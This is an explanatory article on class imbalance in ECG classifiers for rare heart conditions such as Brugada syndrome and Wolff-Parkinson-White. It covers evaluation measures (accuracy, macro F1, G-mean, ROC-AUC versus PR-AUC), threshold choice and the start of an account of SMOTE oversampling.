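# Class imbalance in classifiers for rare heart conditions: oversampling, measured performance and missed diagnoses

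## Why classifiers for rare heart conditions see so few cases

A diagnostic classifier is a program that assigns a diagnosis to a patient or to a recording from a patient. Developers give a learning algorithm many past examples with their correct diagnoses, and the algorithm adjusts the program until its output fits them. In cardiology the examples are often electrocardiograms. A large hospital has thousands of these for a common finding, but for a rare condition it may have a few dozen, among tens of thousands of recordings from people who do not have it. Statisticians call this class imbalance, and they call the diagnosis with few examples the minority class. A classifier trained on such data can be right about almost every recording and still miss most of the patients who have the rare condition.

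In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, Altman (2026) pooled two large public archives, PTB-XL from Germany and Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo from China, to build a detector for Wolff-Parkinson-White, an electrical fault of the heart that is present from birth. Of the 66,951 recordings in the two archives, 142 carry the diagnosis, about 70 from each. Many diagnoses have few examples in larger collections too. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used ECG-LT, a set of more than a million hospital recordings in which 43 of the 116 diagnoses have fewer than 400 examples each.

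### The electrocardiogram and its labels

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG produces twelve traces, or leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles, usually for ten seconds. Each normal beat starts with a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers activate. A tall spike, the QRS complex, follows as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and then a broader T wave as they recover. Cardiologists also read the PR interval and the ST segment. The PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, is the time the signal takes to reach the ventricles. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally nearly flat.

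A classifier processes the tracing as a grid of voltages. In *AI-ECG classification for Brugada syndrome*, Saleh, Hadadi and colleagues (2026) took 100 readings a second from each of the twelve leads and cut a one-second window around each heartbeat, so their neural network received roughly 1,200 numbers per beat. Altman's strongest detector instead used measurements of the shape of a typical beat. Both kinds of program usually output a score, and the developer chooses a decision threshold above which the program reports the condition.

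The correct answers, or labels, can apply to heartbeats, recordings or patients, and the number of "cases" in a study depends heavily on which. Labelling heartbeats makes sense when single beats differ from their neighbours, as extra beats do. But a study may also have heartbeat labels simply because someone cut up a recording. In the main experiment of Saleh and colleagues, 44 Brugada patients supplied 594 Brugada beats for training. Beats from one heart resemble each other closely, so these are far from 594 independent examples. One patient can also have several recordings. PTB-XL contains 21,799 recordings from 18,869 people, and the Chinese archive has no patient identifiers, so repeat visits there are hard to rule out.

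A patient's label can be correct even when a particular recording shows no sign of the condition. Saleh and colleagues also had 717 recordings from 67 people with confirmed Brugada syndrome, and some of these showed no Brugada pattern, because the pattern comes and goes. For Wolff-Parkinson-White, doctors distinguish the *pattern*, which is the fault shown on the ECG, from the *syndrome*, in which the patient also has rhythm disturbances. The archives code only the pattern, so Altman could train a program to detect only the pattern.

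### Four conditions

Brugada syndrome is an inherited disorder that can stop the heart suddenly, often at rest or during sleep, in people whose hearts look structurally normal. Its diagnostic sign is a raised, arched ST segment in the ECG leads over the right side of the chest. Saleh and colleagues estimate that as few as 1 in 5,000 people worldwide have it. Alkhedr, Alabbas and colleagues (2026), in *The prevalence of Brugada syndrome in patients presenting to an emergency room*, cite a higher pooled figure of 1 in 2,000, with 3.7 per 1,000 in Southeast Asia. They found two people with the syndrome among 1,000 emergency patients in Riyadh, too few to estimate a local rate precisely (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7 per 1,000). Neither had come in with fainting or palpitations. Doctors can protect high-risk patients with an implanted defibrillator, but they have to recognise the condition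 first. *Unmasking Brugada syndrome* describes a 22-year-old with repeated fainting whose doctors initially diagnosed epilepsy.

**Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome (WPW)** comes from an extra strand of muscle that lets the electrical signal bypass its normal route and reach part of the ventricles early. The ECG shows a short PR interval and a wide QRS complex that begins with a slurred upstroke, the delta wave. *Wolf–Parkinson–White Syndrome* (Vătășescu, Paja and colleagues, 2024) gives a prevalence of 1 to 3 per 1,000. Many people with WPW never notice anything, but life-threatening events occur at a rate of 0.8 to 1.9 per 1,000 person-years, and children are a particular concern. In one study cited by Vătășescu and colleagues, more than half of the cardiac arrests were in people who did not know they had the condition. A cardiologist can often remove the danger by destroying the extra strand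 through a catheter.

**Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy** is a genetic thickening of the heart muscle. It is the most common of the four conditions, affecting between 1 in 500 and 1 in 200 people according to *Left Ventricular Wall Thickness in Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy and Cardiac Amyloidosis*. But the same review reports that only about 1 in 3,000 people in the United States were being treated for it in 2013, based on insurance claims. It is the leading cause of sudden cardiac death in young American adults, according to *Quantitative imaging analysis in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*. Doctors confirm it by measuring the heart wall with ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, so the labels for an ECG classifier have to come from imaging.

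**Cardiac amyloidosis** is a build-up of misfolded protein in the heart muscle, which thickens the wall and leads to heart failure. The most common form involves a protein called transthyretin. Estimates of its prevalence vary widely depending on who is tested. *What Cardiologists Should Know About Amyloidosis* gives 155 to 191 per million for the age-related type and 5.2 per million for the inherited type, while *Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy* gives up to 13% among older patients who have a severely thickened ventricle and heart failure with preserved pumping function. The harm from a missed diagnosis is mostly delay. Spencer-Bonilla, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Diagnosis of Transthyretin Cardiac Amyloidosis Is Associated With Heart Failure Hospitalizations*, followed 10,327 American patients and found a median of about 490 days between the diagnosis of heart failure and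 that of amyloidosis. Each further year of delay was associated with a 7% higher risk of death or hospital admission for heart failure, though the delay may not be the cause, since sicker patients may differ in other ways. Undiagnosed patients do not get the drugs that can now slow the disease.

Classifiers for rare heart conditions see few cases because the conditions are uncommon and often undiagnosed. At a prevalence of 1 in 5,000, a hospital would have to record ECGs from about five million people to collect 1,000 with Brugada syndrome, and some of those 1,000 would have a normal tracing that day. If 1 American in 500 has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 1 in 3,000 has a record of treatment for it, roughly five in six cases are unlabeled. Any of these patients who had an ECG for another reason may also be included in the training data as examples of people without the condition, which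 the algorithm then treats as correct.

### Counting right and wrong answers

A confusion table counts the two ways a classifier that reports "condition" or "no condition" can be right and the two ways it can be wrong. The table below shows these counts for a hypothetical 100,000 people screened for Brugada syndrome, at a prevalence of 1 in 5,000. It uses the error rates that Saleh and colleagues published for their basic model and assumes they would hold per person in the general population. They might well not, since a third of the people without Brugada in that study's main dataset had a conduction fault that resembles it.

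| | Has the condition (20) | Does not have it (99,980) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the person | 15 true positives (TP) | 2,100 false positives (FP) |
| Classifier clears the person | 5 false negatives (FN) | 97,880 true negatives (TN) |

Three rates come out of the table:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier finds: TP / (TP + FN), here about 76%.
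- Specificity is the share of people without it whom the classifier clears: TN / (TN + FP), here about 98%.
- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who really have it: TP / (TP + FP), here 0.7%.

The missed diagnoses are the five false negatives. If the decision threshold were lower, more people would score above it. The classifier would then catch some of the missed cases, which would raise sensitivity, but it would also flag more healthy people, which would lower specificity. A classifier therefore has a pair of sensitivity and specificity values for each threshold, and a published pair reflects somebody's choice of threshold.

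The startling number is the 0.7%. In the study's own test data, where one person in four had Brugada syndrome, the same model had a positive predictive value of 93%. The program is identical in both settings. What changed is the prevalence, and the link between the two is exact:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The first product is the share of the whole population that the classifier flags correctly, and the second is the share it flags by mistake. When a condition is rare, 1 − prevalence is almost 1, so the share flagged by mistake stays nearly constant while the share flagged correctly shrinks with the prevalence. Halving the prevalence then roughly halves the predictive value. At the prevalence of 2 per 1,000 seen in Riyadh, the same two error rates give a predictive value of about 7%. Saleh and colleagues therefore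 recommend such models for specialist clinics, where suspicion is already high, and warn that predictive value would be lower in unselected ECGs.

### Why a learner neglects the rare class

Training usually adjusts a program to lower its average penalty over all examples, each counted equally. The penalty for an example is large when the program's score is far from the right answer. In Altman's pooled archive, WPW recordings would make up 0.21% of that average, so a program that answers "no" to everything would be wrong about only 0.21% of recordings. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, that a learner minimising overall error can ignore the minority class and still score well.

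Learning to recognise WPW does little to reduce the average penalty that training minimises. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the right answer. A program that scores every recording at 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.693. One that has learnt only that WPW is rare, and scores every recording at 0.0021, has an average of about 0.015. Learning what WPW looks like can therefore lower the average by at most another 0.015. The algorithm can achieve some of that reduction if the signal is clear enough, but it can also lower the average a little by fitting chance patterns in the other 66,809 recordings.

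Even a program that has learnt to recognise WPW well may fail to report it. If a feature of the tracing is a hundred times as common in people with WPW as in others, and the odds against WPW are 471 to 1, finding that feature raises the probability of WPW to only about 18%. With the usual threshold of 50%, the program would not report WPW. This minimises the total number of errors, because most people with the feature do not have WPW, but it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few cardiologists would accept. Some missed diagnoses are therefore due to the threshold, and lowering it would prevent them without retraining the program.

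### Share, number and overlap

"Imbalance" often refers to three separate difficulties: the minority class makes up a small share of the data, it has few examples in absolute terms, and it overlaps with other classes. Intharah and colleagues list overlap and the shortage of minority examples among the sources of difficulty beyond the imbalance ratio. A remedy for one difficulty can leave the others unchanged.

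The share of rare cases in the training data is the easiest to change. A developer can discard healthy recordings or make each rare one count for more. For the main detectors, Altman gave each WPW recording about 465 times the weight of any other, so the two classes had nearly equal influence on training. This did not make up for having only 115 positive examples. The best detector still improved when the training data grew from 90% to 100% of what was available, which added about a dozen WPW recordings. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks true cases above the rest, rose by 0.027.

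The Brugada study more cleanly separates the effect of the number of cases from the effect of their share of the data. Saleh and colleagues kept a constant, mild imbalance of one Brugada patient for every three others and varied how much of the data went into training. The basic model was right 92.2% of the time when trained on a quarter of the data, including 44 Brugada patients, and 96.6% of the time when trained on four fifths, including about 140. The comparison is somewhat loose because the two test sets differed.

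Having few cases makes a classifier harder to test as well as to train. Altman held back 14 WPW recordings for the final evaluation. Detecting one more or one fewer of them would change the measured sensitivity by about seven percentage points, which could easily hide a real difference between two methods.

Rare heart conditions can produce tracings that look like those of other conditions or of healthy hearts. Right bundle branch block, a common delay in the heart's wiring, and some heart attacks can resemble Brugada syndrome closely enough to mislead experts. In the Riyadh survey by Alkhedr and colleagues, 26 of the 1,000 patients had a related ECG pattern that does not by itself establish the diagnosis, 13 times as many as had the syndrome. WPW can look nearly normal, because the QRS complex barely widens when little of the signal takes the extra route. In PTB-XL, where an independent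 measurement was available, the cases that Altman's detectors missed did have narrower complexes. More examples can help a program find the boundary between two such groups, but they cannot separate tracings that carry the same information. The Brugada pattern also comes and goes, and no training method can find it in a recording made on a day when it was absent.

Doubtful labels also make it harder to tell which recordings are cases. Of the 57 WPW recordings that PTB-XL contributed to Altman's development data, 44 had no record that a human reader had confirmed them. Some of the detector's apparent false alarms were recordings that the archive codes as showing early activation of the ventricles, but that fell outside the study's strict definition of WPW.

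Intharah and colleagues sort the usual remedies into four families, all of which rework the patients already in hand:

- Resampling changes the training data, by removing majority examples, copying minority ones or creating artificial ones, as the method called SMOTE does.
- Changes to the learner leave the data alone and make errors on the rare class cost more, or move the decision threshold.
- Ensembles train many classifiers, with resampling or altered costs built in, and combine their answers.
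- Hybrids join techniques from different families in one procedure.

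## Choosing measures: what accuracy and macro F1 show and hide

The most familiar measure of whether one of these remedies worked is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. It has the same weakness as the average penalty in training, because it mostly reflects results for people without the condition.

### Why accuracy fails

The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database contains 48 half-hour ECG recordings from 47 patients, and researchers often use it to compare heartbeat classifiers. By convention, they leave out four recordings with paced beats, train on 22 of the others and test on the remaining 22. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, report that a program that labels every beat normal would have an accuracy of 89.81% on this test set. The beat counts in their paper give 88.6% for the test set and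 89.8% for the training set, so the two figures may be swapped. With either figure, the program would label about nine in ten beats correctly without detecting any abnormal ones.

A classifier that detects some abnormal beats can have lower accuracy than one that detects none. In the comparison by Mommen and colleagues, a support vector machine (an older kind of learning algorithm) had an accuracy of 81%, while their own most accurate model reached 94.41%. But the support vector machine scored slightly higher on the j index, which adds up the sensitivity and precision for the two main groups of abnormal beats (2.83 against 2.69, out of a possible 4). Another of their models was about 94% accurate but recognised only 5 of the test set's 388 fusion beats, a rare type in which a normal and an abnormal beat merge. It labelled 289 of them normal.

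The problem was already known when SMOTE was introduced. Intharah and colleagues recall that a decision tree had an accuracy of about 97% on the mammography data that motivated the method, while always choosing the majority class would have had an accuracy of 97.68%.

### F1 and macro F1

Suppose a hospital tests a program on 10,000 ECGs. Of these, 9,500 are normal, 450 show a common abnormality and 50 show a rare condition. Each ECG has exactly one correct label. A program that labels every ECG "normal" has an accuracy of 95%.

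F1 is an attempt to summarise how well a program handles a single class. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Since 1/precision is (TP + FP)/TP and 1/recall is (TP + FN)/TP, their sum is (2TP + FP + FN)/TP, and so

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A program with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.55. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so the thousands of normal ECGs that a program correctly clears cannot raise its F1 for the rare condition.

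To get a macro F1, a developer treats each class in turn as the positive one, calculates its F1 and takes the plain average, as *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* describes. For the "always normal" program:

- Normal: TP = 9,500, FP = 500, FN = 0, so F1 = 19,000 / 19,500 = 0.974.
- Common abnormality: TP = 0, FP = 0, FN = 450, so F1 = 0.
- Rare condition: TP = 0, FP = 0, FN = 50, so F1 = 0.

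The macro F1 is 0.974 / 3, or about 0.32, far below the 95% accuracy, because each class counts for a third of the score however few patients it has. A micro F1 would not help, because it equals the accuracy when each ECG has one answer. It pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before applying the formula, and every mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. The micro F1 is therefore 19,000 / (19,000 + 500 + 500) = 0.95.

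Macro F1 can reveal some failures that a simpler measure would miss. In *CARDIOLOGENT*, Oh, Rhee and colleagues (2026) gave several general-purpose AI models short ECG and pulse recordings from surgical patients. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, separated normal from abnormal rhythms with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.83. When it had to name one of nine rhythms, its macro F1 was only 0.255. It could tell atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, from a normal rhythm, but it missed the rarer ones. Oh and colleagues' own system scored 0.94 on the first task and 0.449 on the second.

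### Two definitions and a missing value

Published macro F1 scores are not always comparable, because researchers use two definitions. One is the average of the class F1 scores, as above. The other is the harmonic mean of precision and recall after each has been averaged over the classes. The second is never lower than the first, and it can be much higher. For example, a program with two classes might flag one condition far too rarely, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and the other far too often, with a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Each class has an F1 of 0.18, so the first definition gives 0.18. Precision and recall both average 0.55, so the second gives 0.55, about three times as high.

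If a program never predicts a class, its precision for that class is 0/0, which is undefined. F1 calculated directly from counts is still defined as long as the test set contains at least one case of the class, because 0 / (0 + 0 + FN) is 0. Software that calculates precision first needs a rule, and the usual one (the default in scikit-learn, a popular Python library) is to count the undefined value as zero and print a warning. A researcher who instead dropped the undefined classes from the average would give "always normal" a macro F1 of 0.97.

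Mistakes in defining measures are fairly common. Intharah and colleagues checked 71 studies of imbalanced classification and found that 14 defined at least one measure in a way that changed its meaning, or did not define it clearly enough for readers to tell what was calculated. Two of the studies called balanced accuracy "AUC".

### When the higher macro F1 belongs to the program that misses more patients

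Suppose the hospital now has two working programs. The sensitive program finds 40 of the 50 patients with the rare condition and raises 200 false alarms. The strict program finds 20 of the 50 and raises 5 false alarms. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both programs recognise all 450 common abnormalities, that every false alarm comes from a normal ECG, and that both classify the patients they miss as normal.

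| | Sensitive program | Strict program |
|---|---|---|
| Rare patients found | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Rare patients missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 200 | 5 |
| Precision for the rare condition | 17% | 80% |
| Accuracy, all classes | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| F1 for the rare condition | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa, rare against the rest | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| G-mean, rare against the rest | 0.89 | 0.63 |

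The strict program has the higher macro F1 even though it misses three times as many patients. The difference comes entirely from the rare class, where F1 is 80 / (80 + 200 + 10) = 0.28 for the sensitive program and 40 / (40 + 5 + 30) = 0.53 for the strict one. In the denominator, a false alarm has the same weight as a missed patient.

The F1 formula determines how many false alarms can accompany each extra diagnosis before the score falls. F1 is 2TP divided by the sum of TP + FN, the fixed number of patients with the condition, and TP + FP, the number of ECGs the program flags. If a developer lowers the threshold and the program flags more ECGs, F1 rises only if the share of true cases among the new flags is more than half the current F1. For the strict program, half the current F1 is about 27%, or one patient for every 2.7 false alarms. Going from the strict program to the sensitive one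 adds 20 patients and 195 false alarms, roughly one patient for every ten false alarms, so F1 falls. Whether one more diagnosis is worth ten false alarms depends on the condition and the follow-up test. If the condition can stop the heart and the follow-up is a cardiologist spending two minutes on a tracing, most people would probably accept the false alarms.

A developer who knows how much worse a missed patient is than a false alarm can build that ratio into the formula. The F-beta score multiplies FN by β² and TP by 1 + β². With β = 2, a missed patient counts four times as much as a false alarm, and the two programs score almost the same, 0.45 for the sensitive one and 0.44 for the strict one. Setting the weight explicitly is more honest than using F1 by default, but the developer still has to choose β.

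### CODE-II: one program, two threshold rules

The same thing happens with real data on a very large scale. In *CODE-II*, Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,735,269 ECGs that a public telehealth network in Brazil had recorded from 2,093,807 adults. A cardiologist had labelled each ECG with one or more of 66 diagnostic classes. The team trained a neural network on these ECGs and tested it on 8,475 ECGs from other patients, which several cardiologists had reviewed.

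The network scores each ECG separately for each class, so each of the 66 classes needs its own threshold. For each class, Abreu and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data held out from training. On the test set, the micro F1 was 0.706 and the macro F1 was 0.510. An ECG can have several diagnoses here, so the micro F1 is not the same as accuracy, but common classes still dominate it. The gap reflects how much worse the network did on rare classes. The macro F1 here is the average of the classes' F1 scores. The other definition would have given about 0.54 from the same results.

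They then tried a different rule, which picks the threshold with the highest Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The network and the test patients were the same.

| Averaged over 66 classes | Highest F1 | Highest Youden's J |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.562 | 0.945 |
| Precision | 0.515 | 0.182 |
| Macro F1 | 0.510 | 0.274 |

Average sensitivity rose from 0.562 to 0.945, and the macro F1 fell by almost half. Pooled over all classes, false alarms rose from about 58 for every 100 correct labels under the first rule to about 340 under the second. A reader who saw only the two macro F1 scores would conclude that the program is much worse under the second rule, even though that rule finds most of the cases the first one misses.

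Individual classes changed even more. The test set had 32 ECGs with multifocal atrial tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts from several places in the upper chambers. The network found none of them under the first rule and all 32 under the second, but the second rule also produced about 440 false alarms. For digitalis effect, a change in the tracing caused by a heart drug, the number of cases found rose from 0 to 27 of 28, but with more than 2,200 false alarms among 8,475 ECGs, which would be hard to justify in a clinic.

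The results for Brugada syndrome are especially worrying. The table below shows them alongside the results for a few other classes, all using the F1 thresholds. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC measure how well the network ranks the cases, regardless of the threshold.

| Class | ECGs in the test set | Sensitivity | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | 333 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.921 |
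| Brugada syndrome | 22 | 0.092 | 0.992 | 0.672 |
| Sinus pause | 20 | 0.051 | 0.833 | 0.024 |
| Dextrocardia (heart on the right side) | 19 | 0.105 | 0.998 | 0.454 |
| Biventricular hypertrophy | 14 | 0.143 | 0.961 | 0.077 |

The network ranked Brugada ECGs far above most others but flagged only about 2 of the 22. The threshold from the validation data was very low, at 0.008, but most of the Brugada cases in the test set scored below it. Abreu and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to differences in prevalence and score calibration between the two sets. The figures are also very uncertain because there are so few cases of each rare condition.

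The published precision for Brugada, 0.864, seems to result from counting missing precision values as zero. The network appears to have flagged exactly two ECGs as Brugada, both correctly, which gives a precision of 1. But the published numbers appear to be averages over 1,000 random resamples of the test set. About 13.5% of such resamples would contain neither ECG and so have no precision value, and counting those as zero lowers the average to 0.865.

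A macro F1 over 66 classes would barely change if a network missed every Brugada patient. Each class contributes one sixty-sixth of the total, so the score would fall by at most about 0.015. Macro averaging keeps the common classes from outweighing the rare ones as a group, but when there are many classes, failure on any one of them has little effect on the score.

For comparison, the cardiologist who reviewed nearly the whole test set had a macro F1 of 0.844. This score is somewhat inflated because the cardiologist's own readings helped set the correct answers.

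### G-mean and Cohen's kappa

Two other measures are common in this literature, and in the table of two programs they point in opposite directions.

G-mean is the square root of sensitivity times specificity. It was the most popular measure in the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, reported by 41 of them. A program that detects no cases scores zero, and halving the sensitivity lowers the score as much as halving the specificity. The sensitive program in the example scores higher (0.89 against 0.63), which seems right for a dangerous condition. But G-mean does not take precision into account. If the sensitive program raised 1,000 false alarms instead of 200, its precision would drop from 17% to 4%, but its specificity would still be 90% and its G-mean would only fall from 0.89 to 0.85. Oversampling tends to raise G-mean far more than it improves the ranking of patients, so a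 gain in G-mean alone is weak evidence that a method has helped a program distinguish patients with the condition from those without it.

Cohen's kappa starts from accuracy and subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (accuracy − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To get pₑ, one multiplies the share of cases in each class by the share of answers naming that class, and adds the products. For "always normal" on the 10,000 ECGs, accuracy and pₑ are both 0.95, so kappa is 0. Mommen and colleagues make the same point with 100 heartbeats, 90 of them normal.

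Kappa is useful for detecting a program that does nothing, but much less useful for detecting one that fails only on the rare class. Suppose a program recognises every normal ECG and all 450 common abnormalities, but calls all 50 rare patients normal. Its accuracy is 99.5%, pₑ is 0.909, and kappa over the three classes is 0.94, which most readers would take as near-perfect agreement. The macro F1 is only 0.67, because F1 for the rare class is zero. Calculating kappa for the rare condition against everything else fixes this, but kappa then behaves much like F1, as the table shows. The Matthews correlation coefficient, another popular single-threshold measure, is also higher for the strict program (0.56 against 0.36).

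### The dispute over ROC-AUC and PR-AUC

All the measures so far depend on the threshold. The sensitive and the strict program could be the same program set to two thresholds. Ranking measures avoid this by covering every threshold.

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold falls. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random person without it. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is PR-AUC. Guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5 and a PR-AUC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.005 for the rare condition in the example.

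Many textbooks and papers advise using PR-AUC when classes are imbalanced. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that ROC-AUC can be "deceptive under severe class imbalance", because many false positives may still be a tiny share of all the negatives. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) also notes that ROC-AUC does not reflect the absolute number of errors.

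In the CODE-II results, biventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of both ventricles, has a high ROC-AUC of 0.961 but a PR-AUC of only 0.077. One minus the ROC-AUC is the average share of people without the condition who are ranked above a patient with it, here 3.9%. That is about 330 of the 8,461 ECGs, and only 14 patients had the condition. Anyone working down the ranked list would go through hundreds of other people's ECGs to find them, which is why the PR-AUC is so low. For dextrocardia, the same calculation puts about 17 ECGs ahead of an average patient, and the PR-AUC is 0.454.

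Two papers from 2024 argue that the standard advice is wrong. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers of different quality on datasets of 10,000, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives for every positive. They repeated this 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical ROC-AUC and the ranking of the three stayed the same at all three ratios. PR-AUC changed drastically, even though the classifiers had not. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. In their view, ROC-AUC measures the classifier, while PR-AUC also depends on the mix of patients in the particular dataset.

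This matters for rare heart conditions because prevalence in a test set usually differs from prevalence in a clinic. Abreu and colleagues deliberately included rare classes in their test set, and Brugada syndrome makes up 0.26% of it, about 13 times the estimate of 1 in 5,000 for the general population. The PR-AUC of 0.672 would be lower in ordinary screening. Abreu and colleagues suggest dividing PR-AUC by the prevalence to see how far a classifier performs above chance. This is a reasonable way to put a single result in context, but Richardson and colleagues found that neither dividing by the prevalence nor subtracting it makes PR-AUC comparable across datasets, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

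McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, come at it from another angle and ask which mistakes each measure counts most heavily. They prove that both are averages over the scores *t* of the patients who have the condition:

ROC-AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(*t*) / share of people scoring above *t*]

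FPR(*t*) is the false positive rate with the threshold at *t*. The only difference between the two measures that depends on the program is that PR-AUC divides FPR(*t*) by the share of people scored above *t*. That share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so PR-AUC gives mistakes there far more weight than mistakes lower down, while ROC-AUC weights all mistakes equally.

If the highest-ranked patient with the rare condition among the 10,000 ECGs is in second place, behind one healthy person, swapping the two raises PR-AUC by 0.01. If the lowest-ranked patient is in 1,000th place, moving that patient up to 999th raises PR-AUC by about 0.000001. ROC-AUC rises by 0.000002 in both cases. A screening program is most likely to miss patients with low scores, and improving their ranking barely changes PR-AUC. McDermott and colleagues argue that when missing a case is much worse than a false alarm,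 a measure should favour corrections at low scores, however imbalanced the classes are. Neither measure does this, but ROC-AUC at least gives all corrections equal weight, whereas PR-AUC favours those at high scores.

They also raise the concern that selecting on PR-AUC can be unfair to patient groups with lower prevalence. In a simulation with two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%, they repeatedly adjusted the scores and kept the change that most improved the chosen measure. Selecting on ROC-AUC improved the ranking in both groups. Selecting on PR-AUC improved it in the high-prevalence group but, in the more realistic version of the experiment, worsened it in the low-prevalence group. Results on real datasets were mixed when the two groups had similar prevalence and clearer when prevalence differed. A Brugada classifier for a population with both Southeast Asian and European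 patients could plausibly have this problem, given how much prevalence differs between them.

These are convincing arguments against preferring PR-AUC because of imbalance alone and against using it to compare studies. But a ROC-AUC of 0.96 may still not be good enough for screening, because a clinic can follow up only a limited number of people. If the cardiologist stops after the first 250 patients, it makes no difference whether someone is ranked 999th or 1,000th. Performance in the part of the ranking that will be reviewed matters more than the total area under either curve.

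Some measures focus on that part. Richardson and colleagues propose a partial ROC-AUC, which covers only false positive rates up to a limit such as 0.1. It separated two simulated classifiers that the full ROC-AUC could not, and like the full ROC-AUC, it did not change with prevalence. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both standard areas under the curve and instead uses the highest recall a program can reach while keeping the share of false alarms among its flags under a cap. Reporting the sensitivity at one fixed false positive rate is simpler still. In *Angular Gaussian Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Electrocardiogram Arrhythmia Diagnosis*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported an average sensitivity of 0.778 at a false positive rate of 5% for six rhythm categories in PTB-XL. The limit needs to suit the condition, though,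 because at 5% the hospital in the example would have about 500 false alarms for 50 patients with the condition.

### Measures to fix before training

A developer who calculates a dozen measures after training can nearly always find one that improved. Intharah and colleagues counted 21 measures, in 19 combinations, among 24 recent studies. It is better to list the measures, roughly in order of importance, and write down the rule for setting the threshold before training starts.

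1. **Sensitivity for each class, as a count as well as a percentage.** "40 of 50" tells a reader how many patients the program missed and how few the result rests on, which is also where a confidence interval belongs. This measure has been disappearing. Among studies that report G-mean or F1, Intharah and colleagues found that 8 of 9 also gave recall separately before 2010, and only 5 of 21 have done so since 2021.
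2. **False alarms at the same threshold.** Specificity is the minimum. Precision should come with the prevalence in the test set and a second value for the population in which the program will be used. At 1 case in 5,000 people, the precision of the sensitive program would fall from 17% to 0.8%, and that of the strict one from 80% to 14%.
3. **The rule for choosing the threshold.** It should follow from the use. Abreu and colleagues recommend high recall for urgent abnormalities, and high precision for a program that declares ECGs normal, since its false positives are patients whose abnormality goes unseen. A rule might be "the highest sensitivity with no more than 250 flags per 10,000 ECGs", set on validation patients and then left alone. Under that rule, the sensitive program would be the better of the two.
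4. **A ranking measure.** ROC-AUC allows comparison with other studies, and a partial version or a sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate covers the range that matters in practice. PR-AUC is useful alongside them for comparing programs on the same test set. If doctors will see the scores as probabilities, a measure of calibration is necessary too.
5. **F1 for each class, and macro F1 last.** Macro F1 is still worth reporting because so many other studies do, provided the study also states which definition it uses and how it scores a class that the program never predicts.

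## How SMOTE makes artificial patients

The simplest form of oversampling copies minority cases until there are enough of them. This raises their share of the training data, but a flexible model can memorise the copies. In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) saw this in decision trees trained on mammography data. With heavy copying, the trees grew large because they drew a tight region around each copied case, and they recognised fewer minority cases than trees trained on artificial cases.

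The idea of making artificial cases came from handwriting recognition, where researchers had enlarged their training data by rotating and skewing images of characters. This worked because a slightly tilted 7 is still a 7. Chawla and colleagues wanted a method that didn't require this kind of knowledge about the subject, so SMOTE works on the list of numbers that describes each case, whatever the numbers mean.

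### The algorithm

1. Take a minority case from the training data.
2. Find its *k* nearest neighbours among the other minority cases, usually with *k* = 5. The distance between two cases is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their measurements.
3. Pick one of those neighbours at random.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, and place a new case that fraction of the way from the first case to the neighbour.
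5. Give the new case the minority label, and repeat until there are enough.

Step 4 in symbols is:

new case = case + λ × (neighbour − case)

The table below shows four invented patients with WPW, each described by two ECG measurements.

| Patient | PR interval (ms) | QRS duration (ms) | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 130 | – |
| B | 110 | 124 | 11.7 |
| C | 92 | 142 | 14.4 |
| D | 70 | 129 | 30.0 |

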